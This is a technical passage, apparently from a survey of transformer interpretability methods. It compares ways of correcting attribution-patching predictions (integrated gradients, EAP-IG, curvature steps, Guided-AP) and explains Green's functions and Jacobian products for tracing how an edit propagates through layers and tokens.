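Freezing only some operations can make it easier to trace how one component affects another. If attention weights and normalisation divisors are constant, an attention head multiplies each token's vector by a fixed matrix and adds up the results. The effect along a path through several heads is then the product of their matrices and the attention weights along that path.

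*Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2024) uses this to work backwards from a logit difference, such as "she" minus "he", and find the direction in an earlier layer that affects the difference through each path. It holds attention constant but uses ordinary first-order approximations for MLPs. Directions computed with and without the derivative of normalisation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, so this derivative can often be left out when only the direction matters. The size of the computed vector still depends on the norm of the residual stream.

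A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee similar predictions, though. The two directions differ along the residual stream itself, and a patch of the whole stream can have a large component in that direction. This difference caused all of the error in the earlier example of such a patch.

Zhang and Wang cite circuit tracing (Ameisen et al., 2025) as a large-scale use of attribution. It also freezes attention patterns and normalisation, and it produces attribution graphs that show how features influence one another and the output. These influences are exactly linear within the frozen model, though the real model may not respond in the same way. Linearity means that the influences grow in proportion to the size of an edit and that the contributions of separate paths add up to the total.

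Suppose a head gives a token half of its attention, and the token's value would contribute 4 to M at full attention, so it contributes 2. An edit to the token's residual stream raises the full-attention contribution to 5. It also raises the score difference a from 0 to 1, which raises the attention weight to 0.73. The actual contribution rises by 1.66, to 3.66. The frozen model predicts a rise of 0.5, because it includes only the change in the value, while the ordinary gradient predicts 1.5. If the edit changed only the value, both predictions would be exact.

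A researcher can measure how much the frozen model leaves out by making the same edit twice, once with the attention weights held at their base values and once with them free to change. Here the first run would raise M by 0.5 and the second by 1.66, so the change in attention accounts for 1.16 of the increase. If both runs give the same result but the prediction is still wrong, the error must come from something else, such as the approximation used for the MLPs.

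## Can curvature, intermediate gradients or a few exact measurements correct the prediction?

Researchers have also corrected predictions without changing the backward pass, using gradients at more points along the edit, second derivatives, or actual patches of a few components. All three can reduce the error, but many corrections take more computation than patching a component, which gives its exact effect in one forward pass.

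### Averaging the gradient along the edit

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to find the important parts of an input, estimates the average slope that gives an edit's exact effect. It uses the gradients at S points on the line from the base value to the source value:

ΔM(δ) ≈ δ · (1/S) Σₖ ∇M(a + tₖδ), with each tₖ between 0 and 1

If M is smooth, the estimate approaches the exact effect as S grows, at a rate that depends on where the points are. In the saturated example, M(a) = 4σ(a), moving a from −4 to 0 raises M by 1.93, while the base gradient predicts 0.28. If we divide the line into five equal segments, taking the gradient at the end of each segment nearer the base value gives 1.55, and taking it at the midpoint gives 1.93.

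Even a single gradient at the midpoint of the whole line predicts 1.68. To see why it does so well, expand M around the midpoint m = a + ½δ, with the gradient g and the Hessian H also taken at m:

M(a + δ) = M(m) + ½ g·δ + ⅛ δᵀHδ + …

M(a) = M(m) − ½ g·δ + ⅛ δᵀHδ − …

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the curvature terms and leaves g·δ. The largest remaining error is third-order, so halving the edit divides it by about eight, compared with about four for the base gradient's error.

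*Whose Effect Is It?* uses this result for patches of the whole state at a site. If a patch copies only a part v of the full difference Δ, the midpoint gradient leaves an error of ½ vᵀH(v − Δ). This error is zero when v = Δ and generally second-order otherwise. One midpoint gradient therefore predicts the effect of the whole patch more accurately than the effects of its parts.

Each intermediate gradient takes a forward and a backward pass with the edit partly applied. To find the effect of only one component, it's quicker to apply the full edit and measure M. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients with ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task. This method needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt, whereas patching every head at one position needs 1,024 forward passes and no gradients. Intermediate gradients are more useful when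 the same few passes can be used for every component.

### Moving every component at once

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use this idea to find circuits. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), works like this:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the displacement of each component's output.
2. Mix the token embeddings of the two prompts in five different proportions, and run a forward and a backward pass on each mixture.
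3. Average the five gradients at each receiver's input.
4. Score each edge by multiplying its sender's displacement by this average.

Five backward passes are enough to score all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, including those involving MLPs. The method also works when M is the KL divergence from the base run's output, because the gradient is generally nonzero on the mixed inputs, even though it is zero in the base run.

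However, every component moves towards its source value at the same time, so each score is a share of the joint effect. Taking more points won't make it approach the effect of patching one component alone. In the earlier example with M = AB, where A and B start at 0, switching on either one alone has no effect. When both move together, the gradient with respect to A is B, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages ½. Each component gets a score of ½, and the scores add up to the joint effect of 1.

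Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness, or how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour when every edge outside it takes its source value. On every task, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from ordinary edge attribution patching. On subject-verb agreement, the ordinary method missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. But on IOI, with the logit difference as M, circuits from both methods recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by actual patching recovered more than 80%.

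EAP-IG found better circuits, but not because it predicted individual effects more accurately. Its errors were not consistently smaller, and the two methods' errors differed very little relative to their size. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the measured effects but ranked the full set of edges less accurately. They agreed better with actual patching on the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a circuit.

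Measuring each edge's effect accurately doesn't always find the most faithful circuit. When the task was to complete phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with a category, EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while circuits chosen by actual patching, which has no prediction error, did not do as well. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have achieved this by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The choice of M also affects the comparison. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that researchers often judge circuits by KL divergence, so scoring edges with it optimises the quantity used in the test.

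In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) try to choose better points at which to take the gradient. For one edge on IOI, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line, so some of EAP-IG's gradients contributed almost nothing. Their method averages the gradient along a path that depends on the model. Each step moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards the output at the source value. In tests on GPT-2 models, the resulting circuits were up to 17.7% more faithful than those from earlier gradient methods.

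This may help to rank edges, but it isn't a better estimate of an edit's effect. The average should include the flat parts of the line, because the edit crosses them and M hardly changes there. If we sampled only the steeper half of the line in the saturated example, from −2 to 0, the average slope would be 0.76 and the prediction 3.05. A curved path can give the exact effect if we multiply each gradient by the corresponding step along the path, but EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight displacement.

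### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang instead keep the curvature term that the first-order prediction drops from the Taylor expansion:

ΔM(δ) ≈ ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For a residual stream vector in GPT-2 small, H has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. The formula needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which can be computed without building H. After a forward pass, one backward pass gives the gradient. A second backward pass differentiates the dot product of that gradient and δ with respect to the activation, holding δ constant. The result is Hδ, and its dot product with δ is the curvature along the edit.

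In the saturated example, the second derivative at a = −4 is 0.068, so the curvature term is ½ × 0.068 × 4² = 0.54. Adding it raises the prediction from 0.28 to 0.83, which is still less than half the actual effect because the curve keeps getting steeper.

A multi-step version divides the edit into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each:

ΔM(δ) ≈ Σₖ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], where aₖ = a + (k − 1)δ/K

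Suppose that H changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the edit. The error of a single step is then at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. With K steps, each step is K times shorter and its error is at most 1/K³ of this, so the total error is at most

L₃‖δ‖³ / (6K²)

Doubling the number of steps therefore reduces the bound by a factor of four. The true L₃ is unknown, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points on each line. The resulting bound is a useful guide but not a guarantee. It held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

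For the saturated example, the different corrections give:

| Method | Backward passes | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the base value | 1 | 0.28 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 1 | 1.68 |
| Gradients at the middles of the two halves | 2 | 1.93 |
| One curvature step | 2 | 0.83 |
| Two curvature steps | 4 | 1.76 |
| Five curvature steps | 10 | 1.92 |
| Actual effect | – | 1.93 |

Gradients at well-chosen intermediate points correct the prediction better than curvature does, and the theory gives a reason to expect this. With K midpoint gradients, the error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(24K²), which is a quarter of the bound for K curvature steps, and the method needs half as many backward passes.

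Curvature does have one practical advantage for steering: a single Hessian-vector product gives a second-order prediction for every strength α of a given vector. This works because the first-order term is proportional to α and the curvature term to α².

But the correction can also make a prediction worse. Suppose the edit moves a from −4 to −8 instead. M falls by 0.07, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.28. The curvature term is again +0.54, so the corrected prediction is a rise of 0.26, which has the wrong sign and a larger error than the gradient alone. Two steps give a fall of 0.005, which is closer to the actual change than either prediction.

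### Corrected errors in language models

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections in the same experiments used to measure the errors of uncorrected attribution patching. The figures are again average errors for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a share of the range of effects.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
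|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

Five curvature steps reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B on IOI by 82%. For Pythia-410M on the same task, one step more than doubled the error, while several steps reduced it to slightly below its original value. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to displacements too large for a single second-order step, as in the edit from −4 to −8.

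In the paper's main table, one step lowers the error for the top five heads by more than 62% in only one of 14 cases, Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, and the doubtful tokenisation makes that result hard to trust. The paper's text gives the reduction for these heads as 72% to 90%, but an appendix reports that range as the median reduction over all heads in a separate set of factual prompts.

The median error reflects typical heads, not the important ones. In Pythia-410M, one step lowered the median error on factual prompts from 4.1% to 1.1%, but the error for the top five heads fell only from 68.7% to 65.6%. Among heads, the correction works best where the prediction was already good. Some other components improved a lot despite large initial median errors. In the same model, the median error fell from 45.4% to 13.6% for the residual stream, and from 35.2% to 11.7% for neurons before the nonlinearity.

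The large errors that remain on factual completion are odd, because integrated gradients for a single head should approach the measured effect as the number of points grows. Five curvature steps and ten-point integrated gradients have nearly the same errors there, in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B as well as Pythia-410M. More points didn't help on IOI in Pythia-410M either, where the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Very sharp jumps in M could slow the convergence of integrated gradients, but they would probably also make the two methods differ more. Perhaps the measured effects and the estimates refer to slightly different edits, in which case neither more steps nor more points would close the gap.

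Zhang and Wang also used the corrections to find circuits, applying five curvature steps to each edge in isolation on the benchmark where GIM did well. In five of six model-task combinations, these circuits scored better than those from EAP-IG and ordinary edge attribution patching on both of the benchmark's faithfulness measures.

### Deciding which predictions to trust

The same curvature term can warn that a prediction is unreliable. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order prediction:

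reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

A high score means an unreliable prediction, despite the name. At 0.1, the curvature term would change the prediction by 10%, and at 1 it would double the prediction or cancel it. In the saturated example, the score is 0.54/0.28, or 1.93 before rounding. (The score equals the actual effect only because of the numbers chosen for the example.) L4H11, the GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of seventh, has a score of 1.32. One curvature step raises its predicted effect from 0.174 to 0.404. This is still well below the measured 0.765, but it moves the head to 12th, so a researcher who patches the top 20 would now find it.

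A low score doesn't guarantee a good prediction, because it reflects the curvature only at the start of the edit. At a = 0, the logistic curve has no curvature, so the score is zero for an edit of any size. For an edit of +3, the gradient prediction is 3, but the actual effect is 1.81. One curvature step leaves the prediction unchanged, and two steps lower it to 1.97.

Zhang and Wang tested whether the score identifies bad predictions, meaning those off by more than 50%, in Pythia-410M. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen bad prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.70 over 3,600 predictions for heads and neurons. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the predictions, including 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged predictions were bad.

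They also report AUCs above 0.97 after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest displacement or the smallest measured effect. Curvature does little to predict the huge relative errors that components with almost no effect can have. If the score were no better than chance in the lowest quarter, and that quarter contained a little under 60% of the bad predictions, the overall AUC would be near 0.70. So the two results can both be right. The higher figure is more relevant for important components, but sorting components by measured effect requires patching them first.

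The score's main purpose is to save computation by correcting only the components it flags. On IOI in GPT-2 small, selective correction with a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every head and used 28% of the computation, but this result covers only one model and task. With a threshold of 0.3, it lowered the median error by 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B, far less than correcting every component did. This is partly because the score flagged only 7% to 19% of components, too few for correcting them to change the median much.

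The 28% figure also seems to omit the computation needed for the scores. Calculating a component's score requires δᵀHδ, half of which is the one-step correction. Once we have every score, we can correct all the components with almost no extra computation. Scoring therefore saves computation only if we then use a more compute-intensive method on the flagged components, such as several curvature steps or an actual patch.

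### Learning from a few exact patches

Zhang and colleagues use actual patches to correct the predictions for components they didn't patch. Their method, Guided-AP (October 2026), relies on components having similar errors. On a single prompt, it works like this for the neurons in one MLP layer:

1. Predict every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Divide the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of the predicted effect, and patch eight neurons from each group.
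3. Find the median error of these 64 predictions, and add it to the prediction for every unpatched neuron.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest predicted effects among the rest, and use their measured effects.

The median keeps a few extreme errors from spoiling the correction. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.5, their median is 0.03 but their mean is 0.12, which would be a poor correction for most neurons. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest predicted effects, shifting the remaining predictions by that amount made them worse in eight of nine settings.

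Guided-AP had a lower average error than a simpler method with the same running time, which patches the neurons with the largest predicted effects and leaves the other predictions unchanged. In Gemma-2-9B, the error was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. In Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reductions were between 11% and 24%.

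These gains may not matter to someone who only wants to find the important neurons, since both methods found nearly all of the top ten. Rounding may also cause part of the shared error. Each measured effect is calculated by subtracting the same base value of M, so a rounding error in that value shifts all of them equally. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the measured effects with a more precise readout, the reductions for Gemma fell to 10%, 23% and 15%.

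Guided-AP can also use earlier prompts to estimate each component's typical error. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 patches on attention heads over 50 prompts and calculated each patched head's average error. They then added that error to the head's average predicted effect on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this lowered the error in the predicted averages across all heads by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any patches on the new prompts. The patches covered only 13% of the heads in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Qwen2.5-7B, and the other heads kept their original predictions.

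Averaging the measured effects directly, instead of using them to correct the gradient's predictions, gave 6 to 15 times as much error. One likely reason is that a head's effect varies more between prompts than its prediction error does. The gradient already accounts for much of that variation, so a few patches are enough to estimate the remaining error.

The correction fails when the learned errors don't represent the new ones. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error of the averages by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias. They had chosen which heads to patch by the size of the predicted effect, so each head's error was learned from the prompts where that head seemed most important. For any one head, the correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. On subject-verb agreement, the gains were too uncertain to establish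 an improvement.

Learning the errors also takes time, so it is only worthwhile for analyses of many prompts. For 100 prompts, using the same computation to patch the components with the largest predicted effects was better in every setting. Where the correction worked, Zhang and colleagues project that it would break even after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. When they used the learned errors to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt, the break-even point ranged from 1,900 to 24,000 prompts at the smallest patching budget.

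### Comparing accuracy and cost

Zhang and colleagues also ran the main methods on the same prompts and hardware. The results below are for IOI in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The reported error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects. The curvature and integrated-gradient corrections cover only the 256 neurons with the largest predictions.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
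|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Patching the largest predicted effects | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| AtP\* ranking, then patching | 1.29% | 3.46 |
| One curvature step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five curvature steps | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five curvature steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons, and it left most of the error. These times depend on the implementation. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues ran patches in batches of 16 but Hessian-vector products one at a time, and one product took about as long as 15 patches. Better batching could narrow this gap, but a Hessian-vector product would still need a forward pass and two backward passes.

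The fastest method also depends on the accuracy required. On subject-verb agreement, patching the 32 neurons with the largest predicted effects was enough to bring the error below 1%, and took about a third as long as Guided-AP. On IOI, patching alone required 2,416 patches to reach the same target and took nearly eight times as long as Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target with an error of 1.2%.

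Zhang and Wang present curvature correction as needing much less computation than this. They describe computing one Hessian-vector product, Hδ, for all components and reading each component's correction from its part of the result. In GPT-2 small, correcting all 32,491 edges on 100 prompts took 5.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for ordinary edge attribution patching. But when δ contains every component's displacement, each component's part of Hδ also includes its interactions with the other components.

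In the example M = AB, the shared product gives A and B a correction of ½ each, although neither has any effect alone. EAP-IG gives the same result. In general, moving all components together and averaging their gradients gives the same scores, up to second order, as adding a shared curvature correction.

These interactions are large in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared the combined size of each head's interactions (the square root of the sum of their squares) with the head's own curvature. On IOI in Qwen3-8B, the median ratio was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77 for all 1,152. Giving the displacements random signs and averaging over many products can cancel the interactions, but the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of products. For all 1,152 heads, reducing the noise to the size of a typical head's own curvature would take about 77², or 5,900, products. Computing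 a separate product for each head would take 1,152 products, and patching each head would take 1,152 forward passes and give the exact effect.

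## How does a small edit travel through layers and tokens?

A first-order prediction estimates an edit's effect on M directly. The edit affects M by changing activations in later layers, at its own token and at later ones. A Green's function describes these intermediate changes for small edits.

The idea comes from linear response theory in physics. For light taps on a drumhead, tapping twice as hard moves every point twice as far, and two taps in different places produce the sum of their separate movements. The Green's function describes how each point responds to a unit tap at any point, which is enough to calculate the response to any combination of light taps.

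Neuroscientists use the same approach. *Nonequilibrium Green's functions for functional connectivity in the brain* (2020) describes injecting a current into one neuron and recording the response of another. If the pair is isolated and responds linearly and in the same way at all times, the measured response function equals the Green's function between them. Researchers have to estimate such responses in a brain from recordings, but they can calculate them in a transformer from the weights and a base run.

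For a transformer, the Green's function is the derivative of the residual stream at a later layer and token with respect to the stream at an earlier layer and token:

G(ℓ, j; k, i) = ∂h(ℓ, j)/∂h(k, i)

A small edit δ to the stream entering layer k at token i changes the stream entering layer ℓ at token j by about G(ℓ, j; k, i)δ. In GPT-2 small, G is a 768 × 768 matrix for each choice of the two layers and two tokens. Like the sensitivity, G is specific to one base run, so it has to be recalculated for each new prompt.

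### One Jacobian per layer

Write h(ℓ) for the streams of all tokens entering layer ℓ, joined into one long vector, and F(h(ℓ)) for what the layer adds to it. The layer's Jacobian is then

J(ℓ) = I + D(ℓ)

The identity matrix I passes the edit on unchanged, and D(ℓ), the derivative of F, gives the change in what the layer adds. By the chain rule, the Green's function across several layers is the product of their Jacobians, with the earliest on the right:

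G(ℓ; k) = J(ℓ−1) ⋯ J(k+1) J(k)

*Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that the identity carries forward the part of an edit that normalisation removes. For example, if an edit makes one token's stream 1% longer, normalisation cancels the change, so the next attention step produces the same output as before and the edit continues only through the identity. After attention adds its output, the edit usually no longer points along the stream, so the MLP can respond to it.

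### How attention carries an edit to other tokens

We can divide J(ℓ) into blocks, where J(ℓ; j, i) gives the effect of a small edit at token i on token j. An MLP works on one token at a time, so only attention can produce a block that connects two different tokens. The MLP then transforms the information that attention has moved to each token.

The causal mask stops a token from reading later ones, so the block is zero whenever i comes after j. Multiplying such matrices preserves these zeros, so an edit can't affect an earlier token, however many layers it passes through. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for predictions, that a token has exactly zero influence on the output if no causal path connects them.

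Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, writes out the block for a single attention head without normalisation. Apart from the identity, the block has two parts. The value pathway is the attention weight A(j, i) multiplied by a fixed matrix that converts a change in token i's stream into a change in what the head copies. The score pathway covers changes in the attention weights. An edit can change these weights through the edited token's key or query, but the query affects only the head's output at that token. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar exact split into query, key and value parts.

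The key's effect has a simple form. Let v be the value vector of token i and z the head's current output at token j, which is a weighted average of value vectors. If an edit raises the score of token i by a small amount s, the output changes by

A(j, i)(v − z)s

so it moves towards v. In the earlier example of an edit that changed both a token's value and its score, the score pathway accounts for 1 of the 1.5 that the gradient predicted, and the value pathway for the other 0.5.

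The value pathway and the effect of the key are both proportional to A(j, i). If a head's attention weight on a token is near zero, the Green's function includes almost no influence from that token through that head, even if a large edit would raise that weight. First-order predictions of M have the same saturation problem, and following the edit layer by layer doesn't avoid it.

### Two tokens and two layers

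Suppose a model has two tokens, two layers and one number per token. The table gives the Jacobian of each layer and the product of the two Jacobians.

| | Effect of token 1 | Effect of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, on token 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| First layer, on token 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second layer, on token 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second layer, on token 2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Both layers, on token 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
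| Both layers, on token 2 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The 0.91 is the effect of the first token's starting value on the second token's final value. It has two parts, because the edit can move to the second token in either layer:

- If it stays at token 1 in the first layer and moves in the second, it contributes 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36.
- If it moves in the first layer and stays at token 2 in the second, it contributes 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55.

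We can also split the 0.91 by the layers that respond to the edit, by writing each Jacobian as I + D and multiplying out. The first layer's direct response to the edit contributes 0.5, the second layer's direct response contributes 0.3, and the second layer's response to the first layer's change contributes the remaining 0.11. Adding only the two direct responses would miss about an eighth of the effect, even though the whole calculation is linear.

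Let M be twice the final value of token 2, so the gradient of M at the output is 0 for token 1 and 2 for token 2. Carrying this gradient back through the second layer gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for token 1 and 1.1 × 2 = 2.2 for token 2. The first layer then gives the sensitivities of M to the two starting values, which are 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.82 for token 1 and 1 × 2.2 = 2.2 for token 2.

Following an edit forwards gives the same answer. An edit of 0.1 to token 1 becomes changes of 0.12 and 0.05 after the first layer, and 0.12 and 0.091 after the second. M therefore rises by 2 × 0.091 = 0.182, which is also 0.1 times the sensitivity of 1.82. In general, if g(L) is the gradient of M with respect to the final stream, the sensitivity at layer k is

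g(k) = G(L; k)ᵀ g(L)

So the sensitivity already includes every route the edit can take, and it is enough to calculate the first-order effect on M. The Green's function also gives the changes at the places in between, such as 0.12 and 0.05 after the first layer.

### Adding up the routes

With more layers and tokens, each entry of the product is still a sum over routes. A route specifies the token that the edit has reached after each layer, and its contribution is the product of the corresponding blocks. The only route from a token to itself stays there in every layer, because an edit can't return to an earlier token. A 12-layer model has 12 routes from a token to the next one, and about 4 × 10¹⁴ from the first token of a 100-token prompt to the last. Multiplying the layer Jacobians adds up the contributions of all these routes without listing them individually.

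In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculate products of single-token layer Jacobians in models such as Llama 3.1 8B. These products can describe how an edit changes at its own token, but they leave out its spread to other tokens. In the two-token example, they would give 1.2 and 1.1 but not 0.91. Because of the causal mask, the products are exact at the edited token if the Jacobians are computed in the real context.

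Earlier tokens have more routes to the last token, and *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) connects this to a loss of sensitivity to particular input tokens. However, we can't infer much about influence from the number of routes unless we also know their weights. Chowdhury analyzes a wide, untrained model, where the weights are known. In this model, the score pathway vanishes and each token attends almost equally to itself and every earlier token. Each token's influence on the last one then depends only on how attention and the residual stream mix the tokens.

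We can do this by hand for three tokens and two layers. The table shows each token's share of the influence on the third token, first with attention alone and then with attention and the residual stream weighted equally in each layer.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Attention and residual stream | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

With attention alone, the first token has the most influence because it has the most routes. The residual stream gives the last token a direct route to itself, which leaves the middle token with the least influence. Chowdhury derives the same U-shape for long prompts, and it closely matches the Jacobians of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. This match is a good check on the mathematics, but a trained model can attend to particular tokens, so its weights may be very different.

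The effects of different routes can also cancel. Mudarisov and colleagues calculate an upper limit on a token's influence by multiplying the sizes of the blocks along each route and adding the results. If the two routes in the example contributed 0.36 and −0.55, their total would be −0.19, but the upper limit would be 0.91. A low limit therefore shows that a token hardly matters, but a token with a high limit may still have little influence.

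### Forward and backward products

For a 100-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 12 × 100 × 768 = 921,600 numbers in its residual stream, counting one vector per layer and token. The full Green's function has an entry for every pair of these numbers, or about 8.5 × 10¹¹ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 3.4 terabytes. An edit can't affect earlier layers or tokens, which rules out many entries, but about 2 × 10¹¹ remain. The slice between one source site and one target site has only 768² = 589,824 entries, so Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez study such slices instead of the full function.

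There are two ways to obtain parts of the Green's function without building any of the layer Jacobians:

- A forward product starts with one edit and multiplies it by each layer's Jacobian in turn. It gives the first-order change that this edit causes at every later layer and token.
- A backward product is the kind of backward pass that attribution patching uses. It gives the first-order effect of every earlier edit on one chosen number.

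A complete slice takes 768 products in either direction. Going forwards, the same products also give the slices from that source to every later site. Going backwards, they give the slices from every earlier site to that target. Going forwards is therefore better when there are more targets than sources to study, and going backwards is better when there are more sources.

For a single known edit, there is usually little reason to calculate a forward product. Running the model with the edit in place takes no more computation, and it gives the exact change at every later site, including the effects of curvature. *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (2024) follows edits in this way. It describes shrinking one token's vector at the model's input, by amounts that range from slight to nearly total, and comparing the result with the base run at every later point. (If the model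 normalises its streams before attention, the first attention step doesn't respond to this edit, so the edit can't reach other tokens until the second layer.)

Forward products are more useful when many possible edits share a site. After 768 of them, we know the first-order effect of every direction at that site, at every strength, without another run. These predictions are only as accurate as the linear approximation, and they apply to only one prompt.

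A backward product requires a choice of output. To measure each token's overall influence, Chowdhury takes the gradient of the sum of all the logits, which needs only one backward product. Adding the same amount to every logit changes this sum without changing the probabilities, so the sum is an odd quantity to track in a trained model. Mudarisov and colleagues remove any such shift by subtracting the mean logit before measuring sensitivity. The choice of output matters less in an untrained model, because the influence has nearly the same pattern across tokens for every output.

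Averaging is another way to make the Green's function smaller. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which takes the Green's function from a given layer to the final layer and averages it over source tokens, all target tokens from the source onwards, and 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual readout produces a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

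The lens uses an average because it is meant to capture what an activation generally does rather than its role in one prompt. This makes it less suitable for predicting the effect of a particular edit. In the two-token example, the three possible effects are 1.2, 0.91 and 1.1. Their average is 1.07, about 18% higher than the first token's effect on the second, which is 0.91. Effects with opposite signs could cancel completely in the average.

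### Treating depth as continuous

The product of Jacobians is already a Green's function in the sense used in physics textbooks, where it is the inverse of a linear operator. Collect the changes at all layers into one vector x, and let K be the matrix that carries each layer's changes to the next layer. If s contains the edits, then x = Kx + s, so

x = (I − K)⁻¹s = (I + K + K² + …)s

Each power of K carries the edit one layer further, and the series stops at the last layer. *SILVA Networks as Structured Implicit Layers and Vector Attractors* (2026) applies the same formula to networks that repeat one update many times. In those networks, the series can have infinitely many terms, and it converges only if the update shrinks changes.

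In their field theory, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez replace the layers with a continuous depth t. The residual stream becomes a field R(t, x), which has a vector at every depth t and token position x. In this picture, a layer is a short step in t, and an edit is a source term s that is zero except at the edited depth and token:

∂R/∂t = F(R) + s

For a small edit, the change δR in the field then follows

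∂δR(t, x)/∂t = ∫ L(t; x, y) δR(t, y) dy + s(t, x)

Here L(t; x, y) is the rate at which a change at token y alters the stream at token x. It corresponds to D in the layer Jacobian, and the integral adds up the contributions of all tokens. The Green's function starts as the identity at the depth of the edit and then evolves according to ∂G/∂t = LG. In the real network, each layer instead multiplies G by I + D. Solving a similar equation backwards from the output gives the sensitivity.

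The continuous version mainly adds a connection to existing mathematics. Researchers in optimal control use the same pair of forward and backward equations, and Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez use them to pose the inverse problem of finding an edit that produces a desired effect. The notation also gives models with different numbers of layers a common scale, so layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 are both at depth 0.5. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez suggest that responses measured in a small model could help find good places for edits in a larger one, but they don't test this.

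The paper also allows a source to extend over a range of depths and presents this as the counterpart of patching several consecutive layers. The match isn't exact, because such a source adds the displacement again at each depth, whereas patching holds the stream at its source value.

The continuous equations don't make predictions more accurate and may make them slightly worse. If each layer in the two-token example made its change gradually, at a constant rate, instead of in one step, the change would build on itself within each layer. The effect of token 1 on token 2 would then be 1.00 instead of 0.91.

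The two versions agree closely only if each layer's own derivative, D, is small compared with the identity. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the size of D relative to the whole Jacobian in Llama 3.1 8B. The ratio fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones, so D is far from small even in the late layers. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez call the continuum an idealisation and make all their measurements on the actual layers.

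### Responses to a change in the training data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference*, also use linear response theory, but the change they consider is to the training data. They mix a small share h of a second dataset, such as code from GitHub, into the original one. Instead of a single set of trained weights, they consider a probability distribution over weights, in which weights with a lower loss are more likely. A susceptibility measures how the average of some quantity φ over this distribution starts to change as h increases from zero:

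χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

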